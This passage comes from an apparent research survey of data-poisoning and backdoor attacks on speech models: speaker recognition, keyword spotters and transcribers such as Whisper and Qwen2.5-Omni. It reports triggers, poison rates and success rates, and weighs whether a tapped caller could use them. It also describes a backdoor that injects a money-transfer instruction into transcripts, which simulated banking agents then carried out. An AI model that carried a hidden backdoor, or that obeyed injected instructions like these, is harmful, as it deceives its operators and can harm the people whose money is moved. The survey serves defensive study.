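The network confused one click's target with another's in at most 0.35% of tests, even with fifty similar sounds to distinguish. When the researchers used one click for twenty different targets, the model chose the intended one only 5.08% of the time and one of the other nineteen 94.71% of the time. The click was linked to all twenty people and did not indicate which one was intended, so the model did about as well as a random guess among them. Such a trigger would be useless for impersonating a particular person but good enough for a speaker who only wanted to avoid being identified.

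### From identification to verification

To impersonate someone enrolled after training (the victim), Fortier and colleagues compare the victim with every speaker in the training set and target the most similar one. If the click moves a recording close to that speaker, it may also move it close enough to the victim to pass.

The researchers first reused a model with twenty targets and looked for the best victim for each among the 1,211 enrolled speakers. The similarities ranged from 0.33 to 0.73, and most of the success rates were below 20%. They then trained another model with the targets that gave the twenty closest matches between the training set and the enrolled speakers, with similarities from 0.75 to 0.98. Several attacks on pairs above 0.80 now succeeded more than 90% of the time, although others failed despite high similarity. The equal error rate was 2.55%, compared with 2.38% without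 poisoning. (A similarity of 0.98 is so high that one might wonder whether some pairs were recordings of the same person under two names.)

Most enrolled speakers had no training speaker who sounded that similar. Their closest match usually had a similarity of 0.50 to 0.70, where the attack worked much less often. Finding the match also requires recordings of the victim, access to the training speakers and a clean model to compare them with. Fortier and colleagues conclude that the threat to verification is limited in realistic conditions. They used the equal-error threshold, and a stricter one would make the differences between the matched speaker and the victim harder to overcome.

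A larger training set would offer more potential stand-ins, but the attacker would still have to know about them, and a tapped caller normally doesn't know who is in the training set or whom the operator will enrol. Fortier and colleagues also introduced all the poisoned recordings at once, whereas a caller would add them over months, perhaps across several rounds of retraining. The researchers leave this gradual poisoning to future work.

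### Emotion in the speaker's voice

A trigger can also be a change in the speaker's voice, which, unlike a click made with a pen, needs no equipment. In *EmoBack*, Schoof, Conti and colleagues (2024) used emotional prosody as the trigger, meaning the changes in pitch, loudness, rhythm and tone that make someone sound sad or angry. They imagine a police system that has voice samples from suspects and puts everyone else in an "innocent" class. A suspect who always spoke with the trigger emotion might pass as innocent.

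The researchers used existing emotional recordings rather than synthesising the emotions. The recordings came from the Emotional Speech Database (ESD), which has ten English and ten Chinese speakers, and from RAVDESS, in which 24 actors perform eight emotions. To plant a sad trigger, for example, they removed the target's own sad recordings and relabelled other people's sad recordings as the target's. They poisoned 5% or 10% of the training recordings.

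ECAPA-TDNN was the most vulnerable model. At the 10% poison rate, it identified 82.0% to 95.3% of triggered English recordings and 85.5% to 98.9% of Chinese ones as the target speaker, depending on the emotion and the target's sex. The attack succeeded less often against the x-vector model, at 52.4% to 76.3% in English. Success rates on RAVDESS were lower, perhaps because it supplied only 1,440 recordings. The lower poison rate generally weakened the attack, and in one x-vector test success fell to 45.2%.

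The way Schoof and colleagues built the training set probably helped the attack a good deal. They deleted recordings with the trigger emotion until that emotion's share of the dataset matched the poison rate, which seems to mean that nearly all the sad speech in the training set was labeled with the target's name. Real intercepts would also include sad speech from hundreds of other people, labeled with their own names, and those examples would contradict the backdoor.

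The problem is clearer with the neutral trigger, which had some of the highest success rates. Most ordinary phone calls are presumably fairly neutral, so a police model that identified all neutral speakers as one man would fail as soon as anyone used it. Such a model could look accurate in the experiment because the clean test recordings contained the other emotions.

Schoof and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor by pruning, which deletes parts of a network that are mostly inactive on clean speech. Deleting them might disable the backdoor without harming normal recognition. Light pruning across many layers worked best. When the trigger was a surprised voice, it cut the attack success rate by around 40% with almost no loss of accuracy on clean speech. Heavier pruning reduced both attack success and clean accuracy. Pruning was less effective against neutral triggers, possibly because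 the network processes them with much the same parts it needs for normal speech.

These results make vocal triggers plausible, but they do not establish that a caller could use one. The same speakers appeared in training and testing, and they acted out emotions in a recording session rather than sustaining them through an ordinary phone call. The attacker also had to change the labels, so the suspect in the police scenario would need an accomplice with access to the training data, or a labelling system that happened to make the same changes by mistake.

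### Triggers made by editing the recording

Attackers who can edit the audio have many more options. *Speed Master* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the playback speed of recordings and relabels them as the target speaker. One version lets the pitch change with the speed, while the other keeps it constant. On LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb1, with ECAPA-TDNN and RawNet3, the attack succeeded between 98.72% and 99.64% of the time. The version that changes the pitch required poisoning only 0.6% of the training recordings, and the other required 2%.

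Ye and colleagues argue that a change of speed makes an inconspicuous trigger because people naturally talk faster or slower. Their experiments changed the speed with software, which stretches every sound by the same proportion. Someone who slows down tends to lengthen some sounds and pauses much more than others, so a person may not be able to reproduce the trigger.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modulation-Based Backdoors*, impose a slow, regular pattern on the speech. Their amplitude trigger makes the voice swell and fade. They call their other trigger frequency modulation, but it multiplies the speech by a wave whose rhythm speeds up and slows down, so it sounds more like an uneven flutter in loudness than a change of pitch. At a 5% poison rate, across four models and two datasets, the frequency trigger succeeded 97.05% to 99.23% of the time and the amplitude trigger succeeded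 94.76% to 97.98% of the time.

Those figures held up better for speed changes than for amplitude modulation when Xiong and colleagues retested both at a 5% poison rate to compare them with their own attack. Speed changes had success rates of 92.59% to 99.93%, while amplitude modulation ranged from 61.27% to 97.83%. The lowest rate was on LibriSpeech with RawNet3, where Cai and colleagues had reported 96.62%. The two groups trained their models differently, and researchers who propose a new attack have little reason to tune older ones carefully. Still, the gap is a reason not to rank triggers by success rates from different papers.

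Xiong and colleagues' delay filter averaged 97.00% success, also at a 5% poison rate. If the training set were divided evenly among its 251 speakers, each would supply about 0.4% of it, so about a dozen poisoned recordings would carry the target's name for every genuine one.

Xiong and colleagues also tested whether their model had learned the trigger from the timing of the sound waves or the strength of each frequency. The altered timing alone made the model choose the target in 99.80% of tests, but the altered strengths alone did so in 0.30%, about the same as clean speech. Undoing the delays removed the effect. The backdoor was also specific, since moving the filter's centre by 500 Hz reduced success from 98.70% to 1.50% or less. A human voice could hardly imitate such a trigger, so a caller would need software or equipment to add it before the speech reached the phone line.

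Some edited triggers still work after being played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded. Ye and colleagues, who had added simulated echo and noise during training, played 100 constant-pitch recordings through a loudspeaker in a conference room, recorded them again and achieved 90% success on both models. Xiong and colleagues played 200 recordings for each model from a smartphone to a computer one metre away. The success rate was 96.5% for ECAPA-TDNN, 99.0% for x-vector and 78.0% for RawNet3, compared with 96.0% for RawNet3 without playback.

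In both experiments, the researchers planted the backdoor with digitally edited training recordings, and the sound left the computer only when they activated it. A caller would have to send the trigger through the phone line both to plant the backdoor and to activate it, and enough of the trigger would have to remain in the training recordings for the model to learn it.

Labels are the other obstacle. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their attack performs poorly when the labels stay correct, and Xiong and colleagues leave that case to future work. High success rates with false labels are therefore very little evidence that a caller who can change only the sound would succeed. In the table below, poison rates refer to the training set, and the ranges cover different models and datasets.

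| Study and trigger | Dataset | Poison rate | Attack success rate | Who sets the labels? | Did the sound leave the computer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues: a tone for each cluster | TIMIT, VoxCeleb | 15% of recordings | 45.0–63.5%, counting any of 20 triggers | Speakers apparently keep their own labels, but the attacker can edit the whole set | No |
| Zhao and colleagues: any remark in the attacker's voice | TIMIT, VoxCeleb1 | 1–25% of training batches | 74.8–91.0% with an altered loss; 22.1–36.1% with replaced recordings only | Attacker, who also runs the training | No |
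| Fortier and colleagues: clicks, identification | VoxCeleb2 | 0.85% for one target; 16.63% for fifty | 97.49% for one target; 65.98% on average for fifty | Attacker | No |
| Fortier and colleagues: clicks, verification | VoxCeleb2 for training, VoxCeleb1 for testing | About 17% | Mostly below 20%; above 90% for several very similar pairs | Attacker | No |
| Schoof and colleagues: emotion | ESD, RAVDESS | 5% or 10% | 52.4–98.9% on ESD at the 10% rate | Attacker | Speakers performed the emotions for the datasets; no playback test |
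| Ye and colleagues: playback speed | LibriSpeech, VoxCeleb1 | 0.6% or 2% | 98.72–99.64%; 90% after playback | Attacker | Yes, in a conference room, but only to activate the trigger |
| Cai and colleagues: modulation | LibriSpeech, VoxCeleb1 | 5% | 94.76–99.23% | Attacker, it appears | Yes, according to the researchers |
| Xiong and colleagues: frequency-dependent delay | LibriSpeech, VoxCeleb1 | 5% | 94.66–99.70%; 78.0–99.0% after playback | Attacker | Yes, over one metre, but only to activate the trigger |

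## How have poisoned recordings changed what keyword spotters and transcribers output?

Backdoors in keyword spotters and speech recognisers change the words an operator gets from a recording. That could help a caller more than a false identity would, because an analyst searching for a word may never play a call that the search misses. Most of the experiments were on small classifiers that process one word at a time, and the attacks succeeded very often. Full transcription is harder to control, and the attackers in the experiments below had to falsify the training transcripts.

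### Classifiers that recognise one word

In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2021) used a 21 kHz tone, which people cannot hear, as a trigger. They added it to a few one-word recordings from Speech Commands and relabelled them as "on" or "off". They trained two convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in the sound, and an LSTM, which processes the sound in sequence. With less than 1% of the training recordings poisoned, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time. Most tests of the convolutional networks used at most 80 poisoned recordings, or 0.59% of a ten-word training set and 0.21% of a larger 30-word set. The LSTM learned the trigger less readily. Accuracy on clean speech fell by at most about 1.6 percentage points.

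The choice of dataset probably made the tone easier to learn. A digital recording can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate. Speech Commands has a sampling rate of 16 kHz, so it contains nothing above 8 kHz, and the researchers converted every clip to 44.1 kHz before adding the tone. The conversion makes room for high frequencies but does not supply any, so the tone sat in a band that was empty in all the clean recordings. Koffas and colleagues acknowledge that if the recordings have a sampling rate below 42 kHz, an attacker would have to modify the whole training set. (Ordinary telephone speech is far below that.)

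The tone also activated the backdoor in a poisoned ten-word model running on a smartphone. Played from home cinema speakers up to a metre away, it worked more than 80% of the time, but only in silence, because it was too quiet to overcome speech. The attack can therefore make a device report a word when nobody is speaking, but it can't change what the device reports when someone is.

Later triggers used audible frequencies, which avoids the problem with sampling rates. *PBSM* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) raised the pitch of the whole clip and inserted a very short, sharp sound next to the loudest part of the word, where the loud speech makes it harder to notice. With less than 1% of the training recordings poisoned, the average success rate across three networks was close to 90%. Of 20 volunteers who heard the altered clips, 19 found them natural and intelligible, and none noticed the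 inserted sound.

The pitch change is the part of the attack a caller might hope to imitate. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested it alone in *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*. Raising the pitch by five semitones succeeded 73.1% to 85.7% of the time across four networks, compared with 90.1% to 95.8% when they also inserted the sharp sound. Raising it by one semitone succeeded only 5.1% to 38.2% of the time. Many people can speak five semitones higher than usual, but doing so leaves the resonances of their mouth and throat mostly unchanged, whereas the software raises every frequency in the recording, including those resonances. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a human voice could activate the backdoor.

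*VSVC* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used voice conversion software, which makes a recording sound as if another person had said the same words. The trigger is that person's timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and loudness. The attacker converts a few training clips to that timbre and relabels them as the target word. With less than 1% of the training set poisoned, the attack's average success rate across four networks was close to 97%. Fifty poisoned clips were enough for a 92% success rate on an LSTM, the type of network that had resisted the ultrasonic tone.

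A model can hold several of these triggers at once. In the 2023 tests, the researchers linked three timbres to three different words. The triggers worked 92.8% to 97.8% of the time when the timbres were chosen to sound unlike one another, compared with 87.7% to 92.3% when they were chosen at random.

The researchers made the test clips with the same conversion software as the poisoned training clips, so the networks may have learned traces of the software along with the timbre. A genuine recording of the imitated person might not have activated the backdoor, so this result doesn't prove that a person's voice can act as a trigger.

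In their 2023 paper, Cai and colleagues also tested both methods by playing the altered clips through computer speakers to a smartphone half a metre away. Success averaged 80% for the converted voices but only 53% for the pitch method, probably because the phone recorded the high-pitched sound poorly. When they trained a poisoned network further on clean recordings equal to 10% of the original training set, both attacks still succeeded more than 45% of the time.

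They also tried adding the triggers only to recordings that already contained the target word, so the labels stayed correct. At a 9% poison rate, the attack succeeded on average 81% of the time with the pitch method and 73% with the converted voices. The training set was split roughly equally among ten words, so if the 9% refers to the whole set, as their other poison rates do, they must have altered about nine in ten recordings of the target word. A caller could hardly supply that much of an operator's training data for a common word, but might do so for a nickname that only a few people use.

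### Missing a word in a conversation

These experiments used one-word clips of about one second, and the network chose from a fixed list of ten or thirty words. In the main tests, the attacker also falsified the labels. The attack counted as a success if the network output "left" when somebody had said "right". An operator who monitors calls wants to know whether a chosen word occurs anywhere in several minutes of talk, and a caller who wants to hide that word needs the software to find nothing.

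The short clips make the attack easier. A pitch shift or a converted voice covers the whole clip, and even a tenth-of-a-second tone takes up a tenth of it. In a conversation, a keyword spotter checks overlapping segments, so the trigger would have to suppress the word in most or all of the segments that contain it.

Hiding a keyword is also harder when callers repeat it. If a trigger hides a surname 95% of the time and a caller says the surname ten times, the chance that the software misses all ten is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, assuming the misses are independent. The operator would still find the call about 40% of the time. Planting a false match is easier because one false detection is enough to bring up the call.

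If the operator searches transcripts instead, the attacker has to change the output of a speech recogniser, which produces a sequence of words rather than one label. Two recent sets of experiments show that an attacker with enough control over the training data can do this.

### A person's ordinary voice as the trigger

Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, trained speech recognisers to transcribe the same words differently when one chosen person speaks them. That person's ordinary speech activates the backdoor without any special sound or equipment, even in recordings that were not in the training data. Other people's speech still mostly produces normal transcripts.

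The attack relies on information about the speaker that a recogniser retains but leaves out of its transcript. Models such as OpenAI's Whisper have an encoder, which turns sound into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into text. The numbers can reveal whose voice it was. In two poisoned versions of Whisper, a simple classifier using the output of the encoder's last layer could tell the target from other speakers with about 98% accuracy. One of those versions had not been specially trained to tell voices apart.

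The full method has two training phases. In the first, the attacker trains the recogniser to transcribe LibriSpeech recordings and, at the same time, to name which of 251 speakers is reading. The loss has a term for each task:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{transcription}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{speaker}}$$

The first term grows when the model gets the words wrong, the second grows when it gets the speaker wrong, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. The attacker then removes the part that names speakers. The model produces only text again, but its encoder now separates voices more sharply. (For language models that take audio directly, the researchers instead trained the model to write out a label for the speaker.)

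In the second phase, the attacker trains the model on a mix of the target's speech with false transcripts and other people's speech with normal transcripts. The model learns to produce the attacker's chosen output for the target's voice while still transcribing everyone else normally.

Krčo and colleagues gave the model three kinds of false transcript. The simplest replaced everything the target said with "I am hacked". The second kept most of the words but reversed the meaning by adding or removing a negation, so that "didn't" might become "did". The third added an instruction to transfer $5,000 after the transcript, which a software agent reading the transcript might carry out.

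Their main target was the actor Judi Dench. They used two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes generated by a voice-cloning program, then tested the model on real recordings from other sessions. The fixed phrase replaced her words in 90.2% of tests on Whisper-medium and 97.0% on Parakeet, a recogniser from NVIDIA. For other speakers in the same collection, the false trigger rate was 1.7% on Whisper-medium and zero on Parakeet. Without the cloned speech, success on Whisper-medium fell to 72.6%. Using four or six minutes of real speech instead of two made almost no difference.

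Dench was a favourable choice. Across three runs on Whisper-medium, success averaged 49.9% for Dev Patel, 53.2% for Naomi Watts, 61.5% for Ryan Gosling and 67.7% for Michael Sheen. The table compares Dench's results with these four actors' averages in a wider set of tests. Qwen2.5-Omni is a language model that takes audio directly.

| Model | Attack success rate for Dench | Average for the four other targets | Average false triggers on other speakers in the four-target tests |
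|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 59.8% | 0.2% |
| Whisper-large | 99.5% | 86.8% | 0.9% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 61.9% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 32.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 20.5% | 1.0% |

Results for a single target can be misleading. On the 7B version of Qwen, the attack's success rate ranged from 3.8% to 43.1% for the other four targets. Larger versions of Whisper were easier to attack, and the average success rate for the four actors was only 25.9% on Whisper-small.

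False triggers were more common among people who sounded like the target. For the 16 speakers who sounded most like Watts, Whisper-medium printed the phrase in 10.9% of tests. But similarity did not fully explain the false triggers. In tests of Whisper-large on speakers with Dench's accent, all 22 came from two people. An operator who noticed that two unrelated callers kept producing the same strange transcript would have good reason to investigate.

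The attack also damaged normal transcription. The poisoned Whisper-medium's word error rate on LibriSpeech rose only from 3.5% to 4.2%, but the training data included LibriSpeech. On FLEURS, a collection the attacker had not used, the rate nearly doubled, from 6.7% to 13.2%. Parakeet was less affected, with increases of at most 1.6 percentage points on three collections. On FLEURS, the Qwen models output the phrase instead of a transcript for between a fifth and a quarter of ordinary speakers' recordings, which would be easy to notice.

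### Noise, echo and a telephone filter

Krčo and colleagues degraded the Dench test recordings to see whether her voice would still trigger the Whisper-medium backdoor. The success rate was 81.4% with noise added at 10 dB (speech with ten times the power of the noise) and 83.5% with moderate echo. A filter that kept only frequencies between 300 and 3400 Hz, roughly the traditional telephone band, cut it to 53.2%.

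The last figure is an average of three very different runs, with a standard deviation of 49.0 points. Since success rates lie between 0% and 100%, one run must have been below 3%, one around 60% and one above 96% to produce that average and spread. The runs differed only in details such as which poisoned clips the program selected and the order in which it used them. An attacker could therefore follow the same method twice and get a backdoor that nearly always works through the filter or one that hardly ever does.

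The researchers suggest that some of the cues to Dench's identity lie outside the telephone band. They trained the model on wider-band recordings and applied the telephone-band filter only in testing, so a model poisoned with telephone speech might learn to rely on cues within the band.

### Changing the meaning is harder than replacing the transcript

People would soon notice if a caller's every sentence were transcribed as "I am hacked". A reversed negation would be much harder to notice, but the model learned to produce it much less reliably. The poisoned Whisper-medium made the intended change in 35.0% of Dench's usable recordings, compared with 3.4% for an unpoisoned model. Its word error rate on FLEURS rose to 19.7%, almost three times the original level.

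This is probably closer to the difficulty of hiding a keyword, because the model has to change one part of a sentence and leave the rest alone. None of these transcription experiments trained a model to drop a chosen name. They also scored only the final transcript, not the alternative readings in a search index.

Adding an instruction worked better than reversing a negation. It succeeded 93.2% of the time on Whisper-medium according to the detailed results, although the abstract gives 96.9%. The researchers passed only the transcripts that contained the instruction to four software agents in a simulated bank, and the agents made the transfer in 47.9% to 82.3% of cases, depending on the language model behind the agent. An intercept operator has little reason to connect transcripts to a bank account, but the experiment is relevant to any operator who lets software act on transcripts without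 a person checking them.

### What the attacker controlled

In all these tests the attacker ran the fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model), wrote the false transcripts and decided how often the model would train on the target's recordings. Repetition turned the 20 minutes of target speech into the equivalent of four hours, alongside 3,920 clean recordings of other people. If those recordings averaged ten seconds, they came to about 11 hours, and the poisoned speech made up roughly a quarter of the training mix. A dishonest contractor or employee could arrange this, but a caller on a tapped line has no comparable control over the training.

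The simplest version needs less interference with the training program. When Krčo and colleagues skipped the first phase and used the same amount of training on the second, the fixed phrase appeared in 84.9% of tests, compared with 83.5% for the full method. (Elsewhere, the paper reports 90.2% instead of 83.5% for what appears to be the same test.) False transcripts were therefore enough to produce the phrase, though the resulting model was less accurate on other people's speech. The first phase mattered much more for the reversed negations, where skipping it cut success from 35.0% to 12.6%.

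The researchers investigated what the first phase had changed in Whisper, using 16 recordings that activated the backdoor in the two-phase model but not in the one-phase model. When they copied the output of one late encoder layer from the two-phase model into the one-phase model, the phrase appeared for 12 of the 16. Copying in the other direction removed it. This is good evidence that the two-phase backdoor depends on how the encoder represents the target's voice.

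A caller would need some other source of false transcripts, such as the mistakes in pseudo-labels. But the experiments gave every recording the same false phrase or changed the words by the same rule. Ordinary transcription mistakes vary from sentence to sentence, so they would give the model a much less consistent pattern to learn.

Further training on clean speech can remove the backdoor. Krčo and colleagues tested this on the models whose backdoors targeted Patel and Watts. On Whisper-medium, where the backdoors had worked 55.4% and 66.4% of the time, success fell to 2.3% and zero after training on VoxPopuli, a separate speech collection. Training on VoxCeleb, the source of the targets' recordings, reduced both to zero even when the new data did not include the target's voice. An operator who adapts a bought recogniser to local calls might remove such a backdoor without knowing about it.

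Backdoors were harder to remove from Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. Training on VoxPopuli reduced the backdoor's success rate from 41.8% to 19.2% for Patel, but only from 50.9% to 45.7% for Watts. Training on VoxCeleb recordings of other people reduced it to 2.8% for Patel and 30.2% for Watts. When the new data included the target's own voice with correct transcripts, both success rates fell to zero. That remedy is easy to apply if the operator suspects a particular speaker is the target, but much harder if the target could be anyone.

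### Clicks in a transcriber, and where the backdoor lives

The group that used clicks to attack speaker recognition has also tried them on transcription. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) attacked a model with three main parts: an encoder for the sound, a language model that writes the answer, and a connector that translates between them. Depending on the instruction, the model can transcribe a recording or estimate the speaker's sex, age or emotion.

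For the transcription attack, the researchers added a typewriter click to about 5% of the training recordings and replaced each of their transcripts with the same false sentence. Neither one click nor three in a row affected transcription. When the click repeated about once a second throughout the recording, the model output exactly the false sentence in 99.2% of tests. With three other encoders, the attack succeeded in 90.8% to 93.9% of tests. The model still transcribed clean speech as well as before.

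A single click was enough to change the model's answer about emotion, sex or age, with success rates between 94.2% and 99.3%. Fortier and colleagues suggest that transcription is different because the model has to produce a coherent sequence of words, so the trigger must influence the sound representation throughout. One cough or click would therefore probably not hide a call from a text search. A sound that continues through the conversation, such as typing, would be more promising, but the attacker in this experiment had also falsified the transcripts.

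The researchers then tested which components of the model could carry a backdoor. The encoder mattered most, though the model could still learn a backdoor when they kept the encoder clean and poisoned the other parts. The language model could not learn one on its own. In the most practical test, they froze an encoder from a poisoned model and trained the remaining parts on clean data. The attacks on transcription, sex and age then failed completely, but the emotion attack still succeeded 63.5% of the time.

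Measurements inside the model help to explain this. After the poisoned encoder, the transcription recordings with clicks had an average cosine similarity of only 0.62 to the same recordings without clicks. After the cleanly trained connector, the two versions were almost identical. For emotion, the connector brought the similarity to 0.93, leaving some of the difference. Fortier and colleagues think clean training corrects a false transcript more strongly because a recording has one right transcript, whereas the same voice can plausibly sound afraid or angry.

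They also looked for the poisoned recordings by sorting the encoder's embeddings into two groups, expecting clean and poisoned recordings to separate. The groups mostly divided men from women. Sorting into four groups did isolate the poisoned recordings, but the researchers found that number by trial and error, and an operator would not know in advance how many to use.

The component tests matter when agencies share models instead of recordings, as the NSA and GCHQ discussed doing. An agency that took only the encoder from a poisoned recogniser and trained the rest on its own clean speech might remove a transcription backdoor.

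## What could a caller achieve without control over labels or training?

The attackers in most of the experiments above edited finished recordings, falsified labels and chose how much of the training set to poison. Some also ran the training. A caller on a tapped line controls what they say, how they say it and some of the background sound. The operator controls everything after that, and the caller normally never finds out what the model learned.

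Kamel and colleagues write that attacks on training generally require insider access or a compromised data source, and that the most successful targeted attacks depend on conditions that rarely hold in practice. A tapped caller is an unusual case because they supply data without being an insider.

| | Attacker in the experiments | Caller on a tapped line |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Usually falsifies them | Cannot edit them, but can influence some, for example by lending out the phone |
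| Sound | Edits finished recordings on a computer | Speaks live or plays sounds near the phone |
| Whose recordings | Often those of hundreds of other people | Their own calls, including the other person's speech |
| Amount | Chooses the poison rate | Can make more calls, but the operator chooses which ones to use |
| Training | Sometimes runs it, and often knows the type of model | May not know whether the operator trains a model at all |
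| Feedback | Tests the finished model and can start again | Usually none |

A few experiments come closer to the caller's position because the attacker left the labels alone. They still relied on editing recordings by computer.

### Mishearing one chosen recording

*VENOMAVE* (Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020) made a speech recogniser mistranscribe one chosen recording. A recording of "eight" might be transcribed as "nine", while the recogniser still transcribes other people's "eight" correctly. The attacker edits training recordings but not their transcripts, and adds no trigger to the chosen recording.

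The recogniser's neural network matches each short frame of speech to part of a word, so turning "eight" into "nine" takes a separate small attack on each frame. For each frame of the chosen "eight", the attacker edits some frames from training recordings of "nine" until their representations inside the network surround that of the "eight" frame.

This works because the last layer of the network is linear. Let $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_P$ be the representations of the edited frames, and let $\phi_t$ be the representation of the chosen frame. If $\phi_t$ lies among the others, it is a weighted average of them, $\phi_t=\sum_i a_i\phi_i$, where the weights $a_i$ are not negative and add up to 1. Let $w\cdot\phi+b$ be the amount by which the last layer prefers "nine" to "eight". Training makes this positive for the edited frames, since their transcripts say "nine", and then

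$$w\cdot\phi_t+b=\sum_{i=1}^{P}a_i\,(w\cdot\phi_i+b)>0$$

so the network also assigns the chosen frame to "nine". The attacker cannot see the operator's network and has to compute the edits on substitute networks, in the hope that the operator's network will arrange the frames similarly.

The main tests used TIDIGITS, a collection of recordings of people reading strings of digits in a quiet room. The attack succeeded for 26 of 30 chosen recordings (86.67%), and accuracy on other speech fell by about one percentage point. The attack worked equally well when the operator used a different network and speech from entirely different people, apart from the poisoned recordings.

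On average, the attacker edited only 25 seconds of audio, or 0.17% of the training set, spread over about 390 of its 8,623 recordings (4.5%). The average speaker had contributed 77 recordings, so editing all of their own would change only a fifth as many recordings as the attacker edited.

It's also debatable whether the labels stayed correct. Aghakhani and colleagues asked 23 people to transcribe a sample of the edited recordings, and these listeners wrote the original words for 87.08% of them. A careful transcriber might have given the rest a different label or thrown them out. The researchers therefore accept that the poisoned recordings are not always clean-label. When they made the edits harder to hear, the attack's success rate fell to 43.33%.

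A caller could hardly use this method by speaking, because it affects one exact recording and nobody says a sentence exactly the same way twice. The caller would have to get hundreds of computed edits into the training set, then play that recording over the phone. Aghakhani and colleagues simulated playing the chosen recording in a room, which reduced success to between 33.33% and 73.33%, but they supplied the poisoned training recordings directly as digital files.

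The recognisers also had very small vocabularies, and neither test involved conversation. The digit recogniser had eleven words. On the 35 words of Speech Commands, the paper reports 80% success, although its list of individual attempts appears to show 11 successes in 15, or 73%.

### A whistle on correctly labelled recordings

*FlowMur* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) planted a backdoor in keyword classifiers without changing any labels. The attacker has access only to recordings of the target word and doesn't know the operator's network. The attacker therefore collects other speech, trains a substitute network on it and computes a short burst of noise that makes the substitute detect the target word. The attacker then adds this noise to recordings of the target word. After training on these recordings, the operator's model detects the target word when somebody says something else over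 the same noise.

The attacker has limited knowledge but extensive control over the target word's recordings. In the main tests, the attacker edited 70% of that word's recordings. For the ten words used from Speech Commands, that is about 1,600 recordings, or 7% of the training set, if the words were equally common. The attack also succeeded more than 80% of the time when the attacker edited only 10% of the target word's recordings, or about 230.

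Lan and colleagues tested live speech only for activating the backdoor, which they had planted with edited files. Six people spoke commands while a smartphone a metre away played the noise, and the attack succeeded more than 79% of the time for each person.

For comparison, other experiments used a whistle as the trigger, either at a fixed point in each recording or at varying points. These probably come closest to what a caller could do, since a person can whistle during a call but cannot produce the computed noise by mouth.

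| Dataset | Success with a whistle at a fixed point | Success with a whistle at varying points | Success with computed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten English words (Speech Commands) | 36.17% | 56.65% | 99.83% |
| Eight Persian football terms | 25.76% | 56.33% | 98.29% |
| Longer English commands | 9.19% | 43.59% | 89.05% |
| Ten speakers (VCTK, a collection of English speech) | 14.43% | 59.49% | 98.20% |

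The VCTK test was on speaker identification. The whistle was added to one person's recordings, which were still labeled with that person's true name, and the model then identified other people as that person in up to 59.49% of tests with the whistle. A caller could not edit 70% of the recordings of a common word. But a caller supplies most or all of the recordings under their own name, so they would only need to whistle in most of their calls to affect 70% of those.

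The result still doesn't apply directly to tapped lines. The researchers mixed a recorded whistle into the files, whereas a person's whistle varies from one call to the next. The model also covered only ten speakers and assigned every recording to one of them. Finally, the whistle was easy to notice. In a listening test with 20 volunteers, fewer than 20% of the answers about whistle recordings were "clean", compared with 78.4% for untouched recordings.

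### Spoiling one's own recordings

Some researchers have developed poisoning as a form of privacy protection. People alter their own recordings before posting them online, so that anyone who trains on them without permission gets a worse model. The alterations are meant to degrade the model generally, so there is no trigger to activate later. This approach seems well suited to a caller because the labels stay correct and people need access only to their own speech.

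*WaveFuzz* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2022) altered recordings so that they sounded much the same to people but produced very different frequency measurements. Twenty volunteers still recognised the words or the speaker about 90% of the time. When 10% of a training set was altered and models were trained from scratch, accuracy fell by an average of 6.07 percentage points across speaker and command recognition. With 0.5% altered, it fell by 3.86 points.

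The second figure is surprisingly large, since deleting 0.5% of a training set normally does very little harm. Some of it may be ordinary variation between training runs, as one speaker model lost 3.39 points with 0.5% of the recordings altered but only 2.48 with 10%. Ge and colleagues blame that model's weakness, while Kamel and colleagues take the small effect as a sign that stronger models resist the attack.

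Further training an existing model did more damage. Accuracy fell by an average of 19.78 points at the 10% rate, and by 30.34 points for one speaker model. However, the researchers appear to have used only altered recordings for this training. An operator who adapted a model to many callers would dilute one person's recordings with everyone else's.

Zhang and Huang (2024), in *HiddenSpeaker*, used what researchers call unlearnable data. The person protecting the recordings holds the model $f_\theta$ fixed and looks for a faint noise $\delta_i$ that makes recording $x_i$ easier to match to its correct speaker $y_i$:

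$$\min_{\delta_i}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Adding noise that makes the speaker easier to identify can protect a recording. A model trained on the recording can reduce its error by learning the noise instead of the voice, and it then performs badly on speech without the noise. On VoxCeleb1, this noise raised the equal error rate of ECAPA-TDNN from 4.8% to 24.9%, while random noise raised it only to 5.3%. The other three models had equal error rates between 22.4% and 28.5% after training with the protective noise.

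Another test used one noise pattern per speaker, computed from a single recording and added to all of that person's other recordings. The model's lowest equal error rate during training was still 20.0%. A pattern that recurs in all of a person's recordings can therefore keep a network from learning the voice well, even when every label is correct.

In these tests, every speaker's recordings had the noise. A caller can add noise only to their own recordings, so the network can still learn about voices from everybody else's. Experiments on images suggest that altering only part of a dataset can still reduce accuracy. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 91.16% accuracy for an image classifier trained on half of a collection, and 69.68% after the researchers added unlearnable versions of images to that half. A caller's share of the data would be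 much smaller. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly trained models from scratch, whereas people who misuse data usually start from a pretrained model. An operator would probably start from a pretrained model too.

More recent work on speech mostly aims to prevent voice cloning. *SafeSpeech* (2025) uses the same idea of error-reducing noise against models that synthesise speech. In *SceneGuard*, Sang and Liu (2025) argue that noise too faint to hear is easy to remove, so they mix in audible background sound, such as street noise for a recording made in the street. This had a modest effect, making the recordings 5.5% less similar to the speaker's clean voice, and the researchers did not fully train a cloning model to see what difference that made.

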